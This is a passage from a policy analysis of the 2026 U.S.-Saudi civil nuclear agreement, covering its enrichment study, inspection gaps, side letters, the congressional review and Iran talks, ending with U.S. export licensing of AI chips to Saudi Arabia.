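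Supporters can fairly say the agreement postpones the hardest decision. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect in December 2026. The study would end around December 2028, about a month before Trump's successor takes office, so the next president would probably decide. The delay helps Washington if that president wants to refuse, but by then the kingdom may be offering reactor contracts that a refusal could put at risk.

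### The limits on level and on consent

The 5% ceiling would suit the two large reactors that Saudi Arabia plans to build. Some research reactors and advanced designs use richer fuel, and the kingdom has shown interest in small modular reactors, so it might eventually have a civilian reason to exceed the ceiling. Doing so would be riskier, because uranium enriched to 20% has already had about 90% of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, compared with 71% at 5%.

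Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy finds the 5% limit reassuring and the provision for a second study dangerous. It describes how Saudi Arabia could divert uranium enriched to 19.9% from a declared plant and finish enriching it at a hidden one. The hidden plant could be small and would need little time. Inspectors at the declared plant should notice the missing uranium, but they might not have long to act.

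The consent requirement does not cover Saudi uranium enriched in centrifuges unconnected with the deal, a gap that section 123 leaves in every such agreement. Nothing in the public text would limit that uranium to 5% enrichment either.

Reprocessing has received less attention than enrichment, though the bilateral safeguards agreement provides for it at covered sites. US law is stricter on reprocessing. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a country that imports reprocessing technology loses US aid and faces sanctions, even if the plant is under safeguards, unless the US government grants an exemption. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, calculates that Saudi Arabia would lose only about $5 million in economic aid. The law also penalizes transfers of enrichment equipment unless the plant is under multilateral auspices and management. She thinks officials might be able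 to call the arrangement multilateral because of IAEA inspections, but would struggle to call its management multilateral.

### The side letters and the reported terms

A memorandum from Wright and Secretary of State Marco Rubio refers to two confidential side letters on carrying out the agreement. Congress has the letters, but they are not public. One reportedly deals with exclusive rights for American suppliers. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters may also contain two terms that the *Wall Street Journal* reported but are not in the public text.

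The first is a "black box" plant. If the study favors enrichment, American companies would reportedly build and run a plant in the kingdom while keeping Saudis away from the centrifuge technology, much as Biden's negotiators had proposed. The public text fits this plan because it withholds design data, but it leaves the governments to decide later who would build and operate a plant.

Under the second reported term, if the study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before it could enrich uranium by itself or with another country. Accounts differ on what it would be barred from doing in that time. Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, describes a moratorium on pursuing enrichment at all. Squassoni describes a ban on seeking the technology from other countries, which might leave Saudi engineers free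 to start developing their own centrifuges immediately. The letters may show which account is right.

If the reports are accurate, even a negative study would postpone Saudi enrichment only until around late 2038. AGSI says the agreement lasts 30 years, which would take it to 2056. In his 2019 letter, Perry asked Riyadh to forgo enrichment for the whole term of an agreement. Einhorn's proposed moratorium was also about ten years, but ending it would have required a joint decision. The reported clause is weaker than either proposal because it would expire automatically while the United States was still committed to cooperation.

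Nephew still sees a benefit in the study. If American and Saudi experts jointly found that enrichment made no economic sense and Riyadh later built a plant anyway, other governments would have an obvious warning sign. That would be useful evidence of Saudi intentions, but it would arrive after the restriction had ended, and Riyadh could answer that the market had changed since 2028.

### Inspections at covered sites

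The bilateral safeguards agreement adds inspections to those Saudi Arabia already accepts under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA would carry out the added inspections, and its board must approve the arrangement before any cooperative nuclear work begins. All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the 123 agreement, along with related research, must take place at a covered site.

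Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites and describe the buildings where the cooperative work takes place. It must also report on the manufacture of related equipment, on nuclear imports from the United States and on its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. It must update all this information every year. Inspectors can visit to check whether the information is correct and complete, and can take environmental samples at specific locations. The agreement says they should keep such visits to the minimum consistent with its purpose.

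Inside a covered site these powers resemble those of the Additional Protocol. The differences lie mostly outside it:

| | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Covered sites | The whole country |
| Usual notice | 24 hours, or 2 hours when inspectors are already on site | 24 hours, or as little as 2 hours during certain visits |
| Environmental sampling | Specific locations | Specific locations, with provision for wider areas |
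| Uranium mines and mills run by Saudi Arabia alone | Apparently exempt | Included |
| Centrifuge workshops away from covered sites | Apparently exempt | Included |
| Undeclared sites | No complementary access | Complementary access |
| When a visit leaves a question open | The two governments consult the IAEA | Inspectors can seek access elsewhere |

The most serious omission is access to undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the agreement grants no complementary access to them. If a visit to a covered site doesn't resolve an inspector's question, Washington and Riyadh must immediately consult the IAEA on how to settle it, but Saudi Arabia does not have to open another location. The IAEA could still ask for a special inspection under the basic safeguards agreement, as it did in 1993 with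 North Korea, which refused.

Leaving out purely Saudi mining matters because inspectors can't easily tell whether uranium is missing if they don't know how much a country has produced. They may also receive no account of past work. The two places that press reports described in 2020, the ore-processing plant and the site near al-Uyaynah, would fall outside the new agreement unless they became covered sites. The administration noted in its proliferation assessment that Saudi Arabia had denied the first report and declined to comment on the second.

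The administration's assessment also says the new agreement adds confidence that material will not be diverted. This modest claim is probably correct, because short-notice visits and sampling would make it harder to remove uranium from an American-built plant, or to enrich it beyond the agreed level, without inspectors noticing. They would do much less to reveal a second plant that Saudi Arabia had built in secret.

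Grossi has nonetheless spoken of "added layers of very stringent verification," a description he can defend for the covered sites. Menton asks how much of the Saudi program those sites would include, which depends heavily on who builds it. If American companies build almost everything, most declared facilities might come under the new agreement. If Saudi Arabia buys a Korean reactor or builds its own enrichment plant after the reported ten-year wait, that facility would probably get only the basic inspections.

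Just Security published a proposal that might have met the main objection. It called for bilateral safeguards, with IAEA involvement, that would reproduce the Additional Protocol's measures and let inspectors investigate undeclared activities, while easing Saudi worries about visits to sensitive government or cultural sites. The two governments adopted bilateral safeguards without the power to investigate undeclared activities. Nephew suggests another compromise, in which Washington could accept lighter inspections while the Saudi program remains small but require the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional system if Riyadh goes ahead with enrichment. The public text does not include such a condition. Davenport warns that other countries may now ask for their own inspection systems, which would burden the IAEA, already short of money.

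### What an American presence would secure

The best argument for the agreement is that Americans would learn more about the Saudi program, and have more influence over it, by working inside it than from outside. Jennifer Gordon, director of nuclear energy policy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, takes this view in its *Experts react*. She argues that Saudi Arabia was going to start a civil nuclear program anyway, and that the only question was whether it would work with the United States and its allies or with Russia or China.

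The agreement tries to secure this presence by having Saudi Arabia partner with "Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company can qualify if it has, or has applied for, a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or has funding or authorization from the Energy Department. But the two governments can agree in writing to add any other company, so the public wording favors American firms without reserving the market for them. PBS reported a 30-year deal exclusively for American companies, and the side letter on suppliers may explain the difference.

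The right to sell reactors also does not guarantee sales. The Bush administration expected its nuclear agreement with India to bring reactor orders, but no American company has sold India a reactor since it became final in 2008. The Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia’s Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026) calls the earlier Saudi promise to make American firms "partners of choice" unenforceable. The qualified-supplier clause is firmer than that promise, but Squassoni still doubts that Washington could legally hold Riyadh to a reactor purchase.

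Squassoni puts the value of a handful of reactors at $40 billion to $60 billion, and suggests that the prospect of enrichment may be what persuades Riyadh to buy them. But if the agreement leads to Saudi enrichment, American companies could lose part of the later income, because a kingdom that makes its own fuel has less reason to sign fuel contracts with them.

### Leakage and seizure

The operators of Urenco's enrichment plants in Europe and the United States do not have access to the designs of their centrifuges. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, placed its centrifuge technology in a separate company about twenty years ago. Squassoni notes that this precedent is limited because every country involved already knew how to design centrifuges, and because a few staff at the American plant and its regulator did receive classified design information so that they could keep the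 plant safe.

Saudi regulators might ask for similar information, because the kingdom would need to license the plant, prepare for accidents and describe the plant to the IAEA. The joint study could also reveal some of the technology before construction began. So could access to the hall where the centrifuges run, which IAEA inspectors insist on. Riyadh would have to accept that foreign inspectors could go where its own officials could not. Centrifuge designs have leaked before. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took designs home that became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment program.

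Nephew thinks black-boxing has considerable merit but is not foolproof. He says someone who seized a reactor would still need a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from its fuel, while centrifuges can start producing weapons material fairly directly. He would therefore combine black-boxing with strong inspections, but the agreement's inspections do not extend beyond the covered site.

The choice of machine also affects the risk. The only American-designed centrifuges now operating in the United States can do about 350 SWU of work each, according to Squassoni, against 8 to 10 for the Iranian machines that worry US officials most. If those are annual figures, about 15 of the American machines could do enough work in a year to turn natural uranium into one bomb's worth of 90% material, while the same work would take roughly 600 of the Iranian ones. A usable cascade might need more machines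 to provide enough stages. A plant sized for the two planned Saudi reactors would have around 740 of the American machines. Another candidate, a laser process called SILEX, is not yet commercially available.

If relations broke down, a Saudi government could seize the plant, as analysts warned in 2024. Black-boxing gives little protection against this, since a government that holds working machines may learn to run them without seeing the drawings. The plant could also be attacked in a war, and Israel and the United States have recently bombed Iranian enrichment plants. The public documents do not explain how Washington would defend the American-run plant or protect its secrets in an attack.

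Squassoni argues that a legal enrichment plant can hide an illegal one. Intelligence agencies look for unusual imports, trained specialists and traces of uranium, but in a country with a declared plant these may have an innocent explanation. Keeping Saudi engineers out of the American plant would not remove that difficulty. The missing Additional Protocol would have helped by letting inspectors visit suspicious places elsewhere.

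### Would Russia or China supply enrichment?

Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead of the United States, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Rubio made a similar argument the day after the signing, saying in remarks quoted by MEES, an energy newsletter, that other countries also sell nuclear technology and that Washington would rather be the partner. The Trump administration has gone further and hinted that Riyadh might get sensitive fuel-cycle technology from China, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that opposes Saudi enrichment.

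American suppliers face real competition for reactors. The Saudi state nuclear company has sought bids from Russia's Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO to build two 1.4-gigawatt reactors at Duwaiheen, near the borders with Qatar and the UAE. France and South Korea are US allies, so Saudi Arabia could reject an American supplier without turning to a US rival.

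These bids are weak evidence about enrichment. Russia and China both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, but neither has supplied it with an enrichment plant. Menton writes that neither has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to its customers. Rosatom has a commercial reason not to, because it prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime. Both countries also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under whose guidelines members should supply enrichment technology only under conditions that Saudi Arabia does not clearly meet.

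China or Russia could still offer Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. The guidelines aren't binding, and China has already helped the kingdom look for uranium and, according to press reports that Riyadh denies, process it. Beijing might decide that influence in Riyadh mattered more than following the guidelines. But mining and milling uranium fall far short of enriching it, and no offer of enrichment from either country is publicly known. If the administration had seen one, it would have had good reason to tell Congress.

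Pakistan may be the more plausible source of help. It has centrifuges and nuclear weapons, does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and signed a mutual defense pact with Saudi Arabia in 2025. PBS reports that Pakistan's defense minister then said his country's nuclear program "will be made available" to the kingdom if needed. He was talking about protection, not offering centrifuges. But if Pakistan did help in secret, an American reactor contract would not prevent it, and inspectors with access only to covered sites would have difficulty detecting it.

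The rival-supplier argument therefore supports a reactor agreement much better than it supports an enrichment clause. To justify the clause, the administration would have to show that Riyadh would have rejected American reactors without it. The Saudi refusals since 2012 are some evidence that Riyadh would have rejected a permanent ban, but not that it would have rejected an ordinary agreement, most of which don't spell out the terms of American consent.

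### Suppliers' rules and other buyers

The administration might be able to defend the agreement under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines, which call for the Additional Protocol but accept "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA" while the protocol is pending. The bilateral safeguards agreement could qualify because it would involve the IAEA and need its board's approval. But Saudi Arabia has not committed to adopting the protocol, so the protocol may not count as "pending." The administration's public assessment does not discuss the guidelines, so it is unclear whether officials would make this argument.

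If the United States made an exception for Saudi Arabia, it would be harder for it to object when other suppliers made their own. Nephew asks whether Washington would accept a Chinese enrichment plant in Cuba, or a Russian one in Iran, under safeguards designed by the supplier. China or Russia could cite Saudi Arabia as a precedent, although the comparison would be imperfect if their arrangement excluded the IAEA.

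The UAE has the most direct claim to better terms. The side document that lets it seek new terms provides that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other Middle Eastern partners (quoted in Congressional Research Service 2020). The UAE may prefer to keep its promise not to enrich, since it already runs reactors on imported fuel. But it is Riyadh's rival, and if it asked for the same study and possible path to enrichment, Washington would have trouble explaining why the partner that accepted the gold standard should get less. AGSI describes a Saudi view that the UAE's terms were a voluntary exception and should not become the regional rule, and the 2026 agreement moves American policy partway toward that view.

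South Korea is a less straightforward precedent because it had a procedure for seeking consent long before Saudi Arabia did. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. Trump dropped US opposition to using that procedure in November 2025, the same month as the Saudi declaration. The Saudi agreement therefore can't have created South Korea's path to enrichment, and the Korean case shows that a consent procedure can go unused for ten years until a president decides to allow it.

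The Saudi terms compare poorly with South Korea's in other respects. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and a long record of cooperation with the United States, while Saudi Arabia has no power reactor. Yet the arrangement being negotiated with Seoul excludes transfers of American enrichment technology, which the Saudi agreement leaves possible. South Korea could reasonably ask why a newcomer might receive help that it would be denied.

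Iran can also use the agreement to support its long-standing objection to restrictions that other NPT members do not face. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while the Saudi study could open the way to an enrichment plant after two years. Iran's record of secret enrichment is a good reason to treat it more strictly, but American negotiators would have found it easier to demand the Additional Protocol from Iran if they had obtained it from Saudi Arabia.

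### Who conceded what

Washington gave up the promise it had sought since 2012. In the public text, Saudi Arabia has not renounced enrichment or reprocessing, either permanently or for the term of the agreement, and it has not accepted the Additional Protocol. The United States also agreed to study enrichment in the kingdom and to discuss transferring technology that it has never given to a country without nuclear weapons.

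Riyadh accepted a 5% limit on any initial joint enrichment, short-notice inspections at covered sites and a commitment to qualified suppliers. If the press reports are right, it also accepted a ten-year wait that applies if the study's conclusion is unfavorable. It can't enrich American-supplied uranium without written consent, and it did not obtain a plant, a US obligation to supply one or access to centrifuge designs.

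Saudi Arabia also seems to have given way on the terms that US law requires, though it held out against those Washington wanted as policy. American officials told GAO that the early disagreements included provisions required by the Atomic Energy Act, but the administration submitted the 2026 agreement as meeting all nine of the act's requirements without an exemption.

The comparison with 2024 is less certain. Einhorn heard that year that Riyadh would accept the Additional Protocol in a deal that included an American-built enrichment plant. The 2026 text includes neither the protocol nor a promise of the plant. Each government may have withheld its larger concession because the other did. If so, Riyadh could offer the protocol again when the joint study ends.

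## July to December 2026: the demand for recognition of Israel and the review in Congress

The nuclear agreement that the two energy ministers signed does not mention Israel. On July 23, 2026, the day after the second signature, President Trump posted online that the agreement "will be approved, but is totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, which would mean recognizing Israel. A month later he sent the agreement to Congress without that condition.

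| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Trump approves the agreement in a presidential determination |
| July 20 | Energy Secretary Chris Wright signs |
| July 22 | Prince Abdulaziz signs, and Trump announces the agreement |
| July 23 | Trump demands that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords |
| August 24 | Trump sends the agreement to Congress |
| September 14 | The Senate prints the agreement in its record |
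| September 17 | House Democrats announce a resolution to block it |
| October 15 | Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduce one in the Senate |
| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| December 13 | Ninety days have passed since the Senate printing |

AGSI dates the submission to July 24, which is a month too early. The August 27 issue of the Congressional Record (2026) lists the agreement among the papers that reached the House, and i24NEWS reported that Trump's letter to Speaker Mike Johnson went out on August 24. The difference matters because Trump spent that month demanding that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel while holding back the submission, which Riyadh wanted, before he sent the agreement to Congress.

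### A condition outside the text

Trump's demand that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel is a statement about how he will use his own powers, not a term of the agreement. He can drop it without asking anyone, the next president can ignore it, and Riyadh breaks no promise by doing nothing. A negotiated term would have required Saudi Arabia's consent, and Riyadh would presumably have wanted something in return. The two governments would also have had to settle what counted as joining the accords, by when, and what would happen to reactor contracts if Riyadh later withdrew.

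The demand reportedly shocked negotiators on both sides, according to the law firm Steptoe. The only justification the White House offered that day was that Trump is "always the final deal maker," according to *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026).

Trump has real power over the agreement, but it is awkward to use. Until August 24 he could stop the agreement by not sending it to Congress. He may get one more chance after the review, because US nuclear agreements normally take effect only when the two governments exchange diplomatic notes. Once the agreement is in force, the administration could still hold up licenses for individual exports. But Westinghouse would suffer first, because the administration hopes to sell its AP1000 reactors to the kingdom for tens of billions of dollars. That sale was a large part of Trump's case for the agreement.

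The enrichment provisions give Trump less leverage. The agreement commits both governments to begin the joint enrichment study once it takes effect, so American officials could work slowly but could not refuse to start without violating the agreement. Washington can withhold its written consent to Saudi enrichment for any reason, including Israel. But the study would not end until shortly before Trump leaves office, so his successor would have most of that leverage.

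The administration kept repeating the demand after it had sent the agreement to Congress. *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (Gardner, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who told Reuters on August 25, "The president's position has not changed." Common Dreams, citing CNN, quoted Wright as saying that the nuclear agreement and the talks on the accords "will be worked in parallel." This was a weaker position than Trump's, because parallel talks can finish at different times. Henry Sokolski, who had helped organize the 2023 letter against Saudi enrichment, told Gardner that by starting the review Trump had made it possible for the agreement to go ahead without recognition of Israel.

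### Why Riyadh could wait

Saudi Arabia neither accepted nor publicly rejected the demand. According to Leber and Menton, Saudi media celebrated a "historic" agreement on July 22, then met Trump's post with "resounding silence." Coverage moved to Secretary of State Marco Rubio's support for the deal and to Trump's condemnation of attacks by the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen. A Saudi official told CNN only that the kingdom looked forward to working with the administration and Congress. Benjamin Netanyahu said that Saudi membership would be a "historic leap forward for peace in the Middle East."

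The congressional calendar gave Saudi Arabia a reason to stay silent, as Squassoni explained on July 30. Congress needed 90 days to review the agreement, and the Senate planned to adjourn on December 18. Trump therefore had about two months to win over the Saudis before he would have to submit the agreement to the next Congress, which might like it less. She predicted that Riyadh would call his bluff by waiting. Trump submitted the agreement nearly four weeks before that window closed, with no visible Saudi concession.

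Saudi Arabia also had little reason to soften its terms for recognizing Israel. It still wanted an irreversible path to a Palestinian state first, and the 2026 war with Iran had given Washington new reasons to keep it friendly. The kingdom had hosted some American forces and operations, which gave Iran a pretext for attacks, and the Houthis had blockaded the Red Sea. Leber sees the nuclear agreement as one of the concessions that kept the Gulf monarchies on the American side while many of them were probably reconsidering the US military presence.

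Waiting was risky for Riyadh. Menton warned in July that the whole deal might fall apart if the administration insisted on recognition of Israel. But publicly refusing would have embarrassed Trump, and accepting would have been unpopular in Saudi Arabia. If Trump was serious about the demand, Riyadh could still negotiate later, when the agreement might already be in force.

### "No enrichment"

Trump also posted on July 23 that the deal would include no enrichment, and Wright made the same claim. On July 26, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that the agreement gave Saudi Arabia no enrichment technology or capability, and that all enrichment would take place in the United States and none on Saudi soil.

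The agreement's public text does not support Waltz's statement that all the enrichment would happen in America. Under the wording in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after the joint study, which is to look at technologies "that could be deployed in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia."

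Before the text came out, Squassoni offered a charitable reading of what Trump and Wright had said. Such an agreement grants permissions and possible permissions but transfers no equipment by itself, so the deal technically contains no enrichment. She thought Waltz might have overstepped. Trump could also have been promising to refuse consent if Riyadh ever asks. That would be consistent with the text, but the promise would expire with his presidency, probably within weeks of the study's end.

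Steptoe describes Trump's remarks as a second new condition, that Saudi Arabia permanently give up domestic enrichment. That would contradict what the negotiators had agreed, and the administration left it out of the version it sent to Congress. Menton was not sure that Riyadh shared Trump's view.

The gap between the statements and the text bothered some of Israel's supporters as well as arms control groups. AIPAC's *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a memo from the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, says Trump had promised no enrichment, the highest standards for inspections, and Saudi entry into the accords, and concludes that the text delivers none of the three. The administration nonetheless claims that its deal meets the gold standard, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

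### Why Congress was unlikely to block it

Unlike a treaty, a 123 agreement does not need the support of two-thirds of the Senate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). To block this one, opponents would have to pass a resolution in both chambers, and Trump, who approved the agreement in July, would almost certainly veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The votes of 34 senators would therefore be enough to sustain the veto, even if the other 66 and the whole House voted to override it.

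A vote on the Iran war suggests that opponents of the nuclear agreement were far from the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto. On September 24 the Senate rejected a Democratic resolution to curb Trump's war powers by 50 to 49, largely along party lines, according to Reuters' *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). If the 49 senators who supported the resolution also opposed the agreement, they would need 18 more votes. Nonproliferation has historically attracted more Republican support than limits on a president's war powers, so this comparison may slightly overstate the gap, but the gap is still large.

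Opponents could at least force a vote, because a resolution of disapproval gets expedited treatment. House Democrats had introduced one by September 17 (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Merkley said on October 2 that he had worked with Republicans and four fellow Democrats to secure a Senate vote, which the group expected before December 13 (Dunya News, *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact*, 2026). December 13 is 90 calendar days after September 14, so the senators evidently did not expect a recess long enough to stop the count. Merkley and Markey introduced the resolution two weeks after his October 2 statement (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

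Congress held no public hearings on the agreement, the Arms Control Association wrote on November 30. In September, senators from both parties asked the administration to declassify the two side letters, noting that the government had concluded dozens of other 123 agreements without withholding such information. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who read the classified documents, said they included a blank page labeled "to be filled in later." He argued that Trump had therefore failed to submit the whole agreement, which the law requires (Congressman Brad Sherman's office, 2026). If Sherman was right, the 90-day review period might not have begun, but the senators who arranged the vote were counting from September 14.

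Zengerle reported on December 1 that Merkley and Markey expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next, and that the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. The two senators said they wanted their colleagues to go on record. As of December 5, no result had been reported, and AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

### What the critics objected to

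Some Republicans were uneasy. John Kennedy of Louisiana told CBS on July 26 that he was not comfortable with the agreement as presented, and added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that it could increase the risk of proliferation in the region and make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. The agreement does not meet the gold standard, although Jim Risch of Idaho, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, had said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should.

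The Democrats differed mostly in emphasis. Merkley objected that the deal included neither the gold standard nor the Additional Protocol (*Merkley's Response to Trump's Submission of U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal to Congress*, 2026). Before the text was available, Tim Kaine of Virginia had told Semafor that the lack of added IAEA inspections would probably lead to a vote. Markey doubted that the kingdom needed reactors at all. "This deal is about megatons and not megawatts," he said, pointing to Saudi oil, gas, wind and sunlight.

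Markey's argument is weaker than Merkley's, because an oil exporter can reasonably want to burn less of its own oil. The UAE also has plenty of oil and gas, and it runs reactors under the strictest terms the United States has obtained. The missing inspections are a problem whether or not the reactors make economic sense.

Houthi attacks on Saudi infrastructure in the autumn also raised doubts about whether Riyadh could protect nuclear facilities built under the agreement, according to Zengerle.

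Specialists disagreed about whether Congress should reject the agreement. In September, 24 nonproliferation experts urged members to oppose it or attach conditions. A month later Robert Einhorn, who had proposed a moratorium on Saudi enrichment in 2024, was more accommodating in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026).

### What the next Congress could do

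Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3 but do not take control until January, when the agreement will probably already be in force. Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying to stop it or add restrictions. Their March bill to require a vote of approval would be of little use once the agreement is in force, and it lapses with the current Congress, so they would have to introduce a new one aimed at exports.

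Congress made export licenses under the US nuclear agreement with China depend on a presidential certification that China was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions. The agreement took effect in 1985, but no president made the certification until 1998. A similar law for Saudi Arabia could let the US-Saudi agreement stand but block reactor exports until the kingdom adopted the Additional Protocol. Squassoni suggests other conditions, including a certification that the Saudi nuclear sector is free of corruption.

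Trump could veto such a law, and Democrats will not have two-thirds of either chamber. Their best chance is probably to put the condition into a large spending or defense bill that he would be reluctant to reject.

Congress may find it easier to restrict financing than exports. A Democratic majority could use an annual spending bill to try to restore the earlier limit on Export-Import Bank support for nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had already proposed barring the bank from financing any nuclear agreement that fell short of the highest standards. Republicans opposed him, and he called their opposition "not a good signal." Saudi Arabia is rich enough to buy reactors without the bank's support, but a limit would make American reactors less competitive with Russian or Korean ones that come with state financing.

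Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold the hearings that this Congress did not, question officials about the side letters, and ask who will carry out the enrichment study and whether they have a financial interest in its result. This would not change the agreement. But the next president will probably decide on Saudi enrichment, and a public record of the study's assumptions would make it harder to approve a plant for political reasons and present the decision as commercial.

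### The effect on talks with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 partly over uranium enrichment, and Washington has since been trying to get Iran to stop enriching. Kennedy objected that "we're bombing a country to keep them from getting a nuclear weapon" while signing an agreement with another that the world thinks might lead to one. Sherman, quoted by NPR, made a similar complaint and blamed commercial motives.

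Critics argue that the Saudi agreement makes it easier for Iran to object to being singled out. American negotiators want Iran to suspend enrichment for many years and have reason to want the Additional Protocol applied there too, but Washington has just required neither of Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association wrote in September that this would probably make Iran harder to persuade. By November 30 it was saying without qualification that Iran would not accept either demand unless Saudi Arabia faced similar standards. The September claim is easier to support, since nobody outside Tehran knows what Iran would finally accept.

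Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, raised a different worry, that the agreement could "end up pushing Iran closer to a nuclear weapon," presumably because a rival's enrichment plant would give Iran another reason to want a bomb. This seems less important for now. A Saudi plant is years away if it comes at all, and Iran has more pressing reasons to want a bomb after its recent war with two nuclear powers.

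The administration does not appear to have directly answered the argument about the talks. Judging by its public statements, it might reply that the agreement gives Saudi Arabia no enrichment, that the United States can refuse consent, and that the inspections are strong. A defender could add that Iran built secret enrichment plants, while nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia violated its commitments. Any joint Saudi plant would also begin with a 5% enrichment limit.

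This reply has some historical support. In 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo demanded that both Saudi Arabia and Iran forgo enrichment. Iran refused even though the demand applied to both countries, so unequal treatment is probably not the main obstacle now. Iran's decision on enrichment is likely to depend far more on the war, sanctions and what it gets in return than on what the United States has promised Saudi Arabia.

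The reply works less well for inspections. Iran has applied the Additional Protocol before, so applying it again would not be a new concession. It is also needed more now, because inspectors will have trouble accounting for Iran's nuclear material after the American and Israeli strikes. A defender has a good argument that missing uranium justifies stricter inspections in Iran than in Saudi Arabia, but American negotiators now have to explain why Washington excused Saudi Arabia from a protocol that most countries have in force. Trump's assurances about enrichment will not help them much, since Iran's negotiators can read the agreement themselves.

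## 2023 to 2026: US conditions on AI chips for Saudi Arabia

While Congress was reviewing the nuclear agreement, Saudi Arabia was also buying American AI chips under a system with no such review. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses these sales. It decides who may buy the chips, how many and on what conditions, and it can vary the terms from one license to the next. The US can therefore adjust its chip terms much more easily than the terms of a 30-year nuclear agreement. Outsiders also find the chip terms harder to follow, because the details are in individual licenses rather than in a text that Congress prints.

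### Why Saudi Arabia needs a license

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls on advanced AI chips, which had been aimed mainly at China, to dozens of other countries. Squire Patton Boggs (2023), a law firm, lists Saudi Arabia among them, along with Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, BIS chose countries with a heightened risk of chips being diverted to China. The new controls took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Gibson Dunn, another law firm.

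To ship the chips, an exporter applies to BIS for a license and identifies the buyer and the intended use. BIS can refuse, approve the sale or approve it with conditions. The license requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it should also apply when an American cloud company wants to install its own chips in Riyadh.

In October 2024 BIS expanded its "validated end-user" program to cover data centers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data center that meets the program's standards for physical security and cybersecurity can get approval in advance, and American exporters can then ship to it without a separate license for each sale. Commerce has not described its approval for Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company, as a validated end-user approval.

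The Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a few days before it left office. The rule would have required licenses worldwide and placed countries in tiers, with country-wide limits on computing power for the middle tier, which included Saudi Arabia. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

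Saudi Arabia still needed licenses after that, because BIS kept enforcing the requirement for the country groups it had covered in 2023. But the kingdom no longer faced a published ceiling. Humain could hope for more chips than the Biden rule would have allowed, though it had no guaranteed allotment and its supply depended on what Washington would approve.

### Humain's plans and the 2025 authorization

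The first large Saudi order became public that month, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years, using several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's newest chips.

The AI deals announced during the May tour still needed licenses, and they moved more slowly than the two sides had expected. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* reports that observers blamed China's role in the region and resistance inside the US bureaucracy, among other things.

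The license decision came during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November. On November 19, Humain said it planned to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), the Commerce Department authorized far fewer. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for both Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s.

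If Humain can buy 35,000 by itself, the authorization covers 35,000 / 600,000, or about 6% of the plan. This figure depends on two readings:

- The statement does not quite settle whether each company gets 35,000 or the two share them. The first reading seems more natural. On the second, an even split would give Humain about 3% of its plan.
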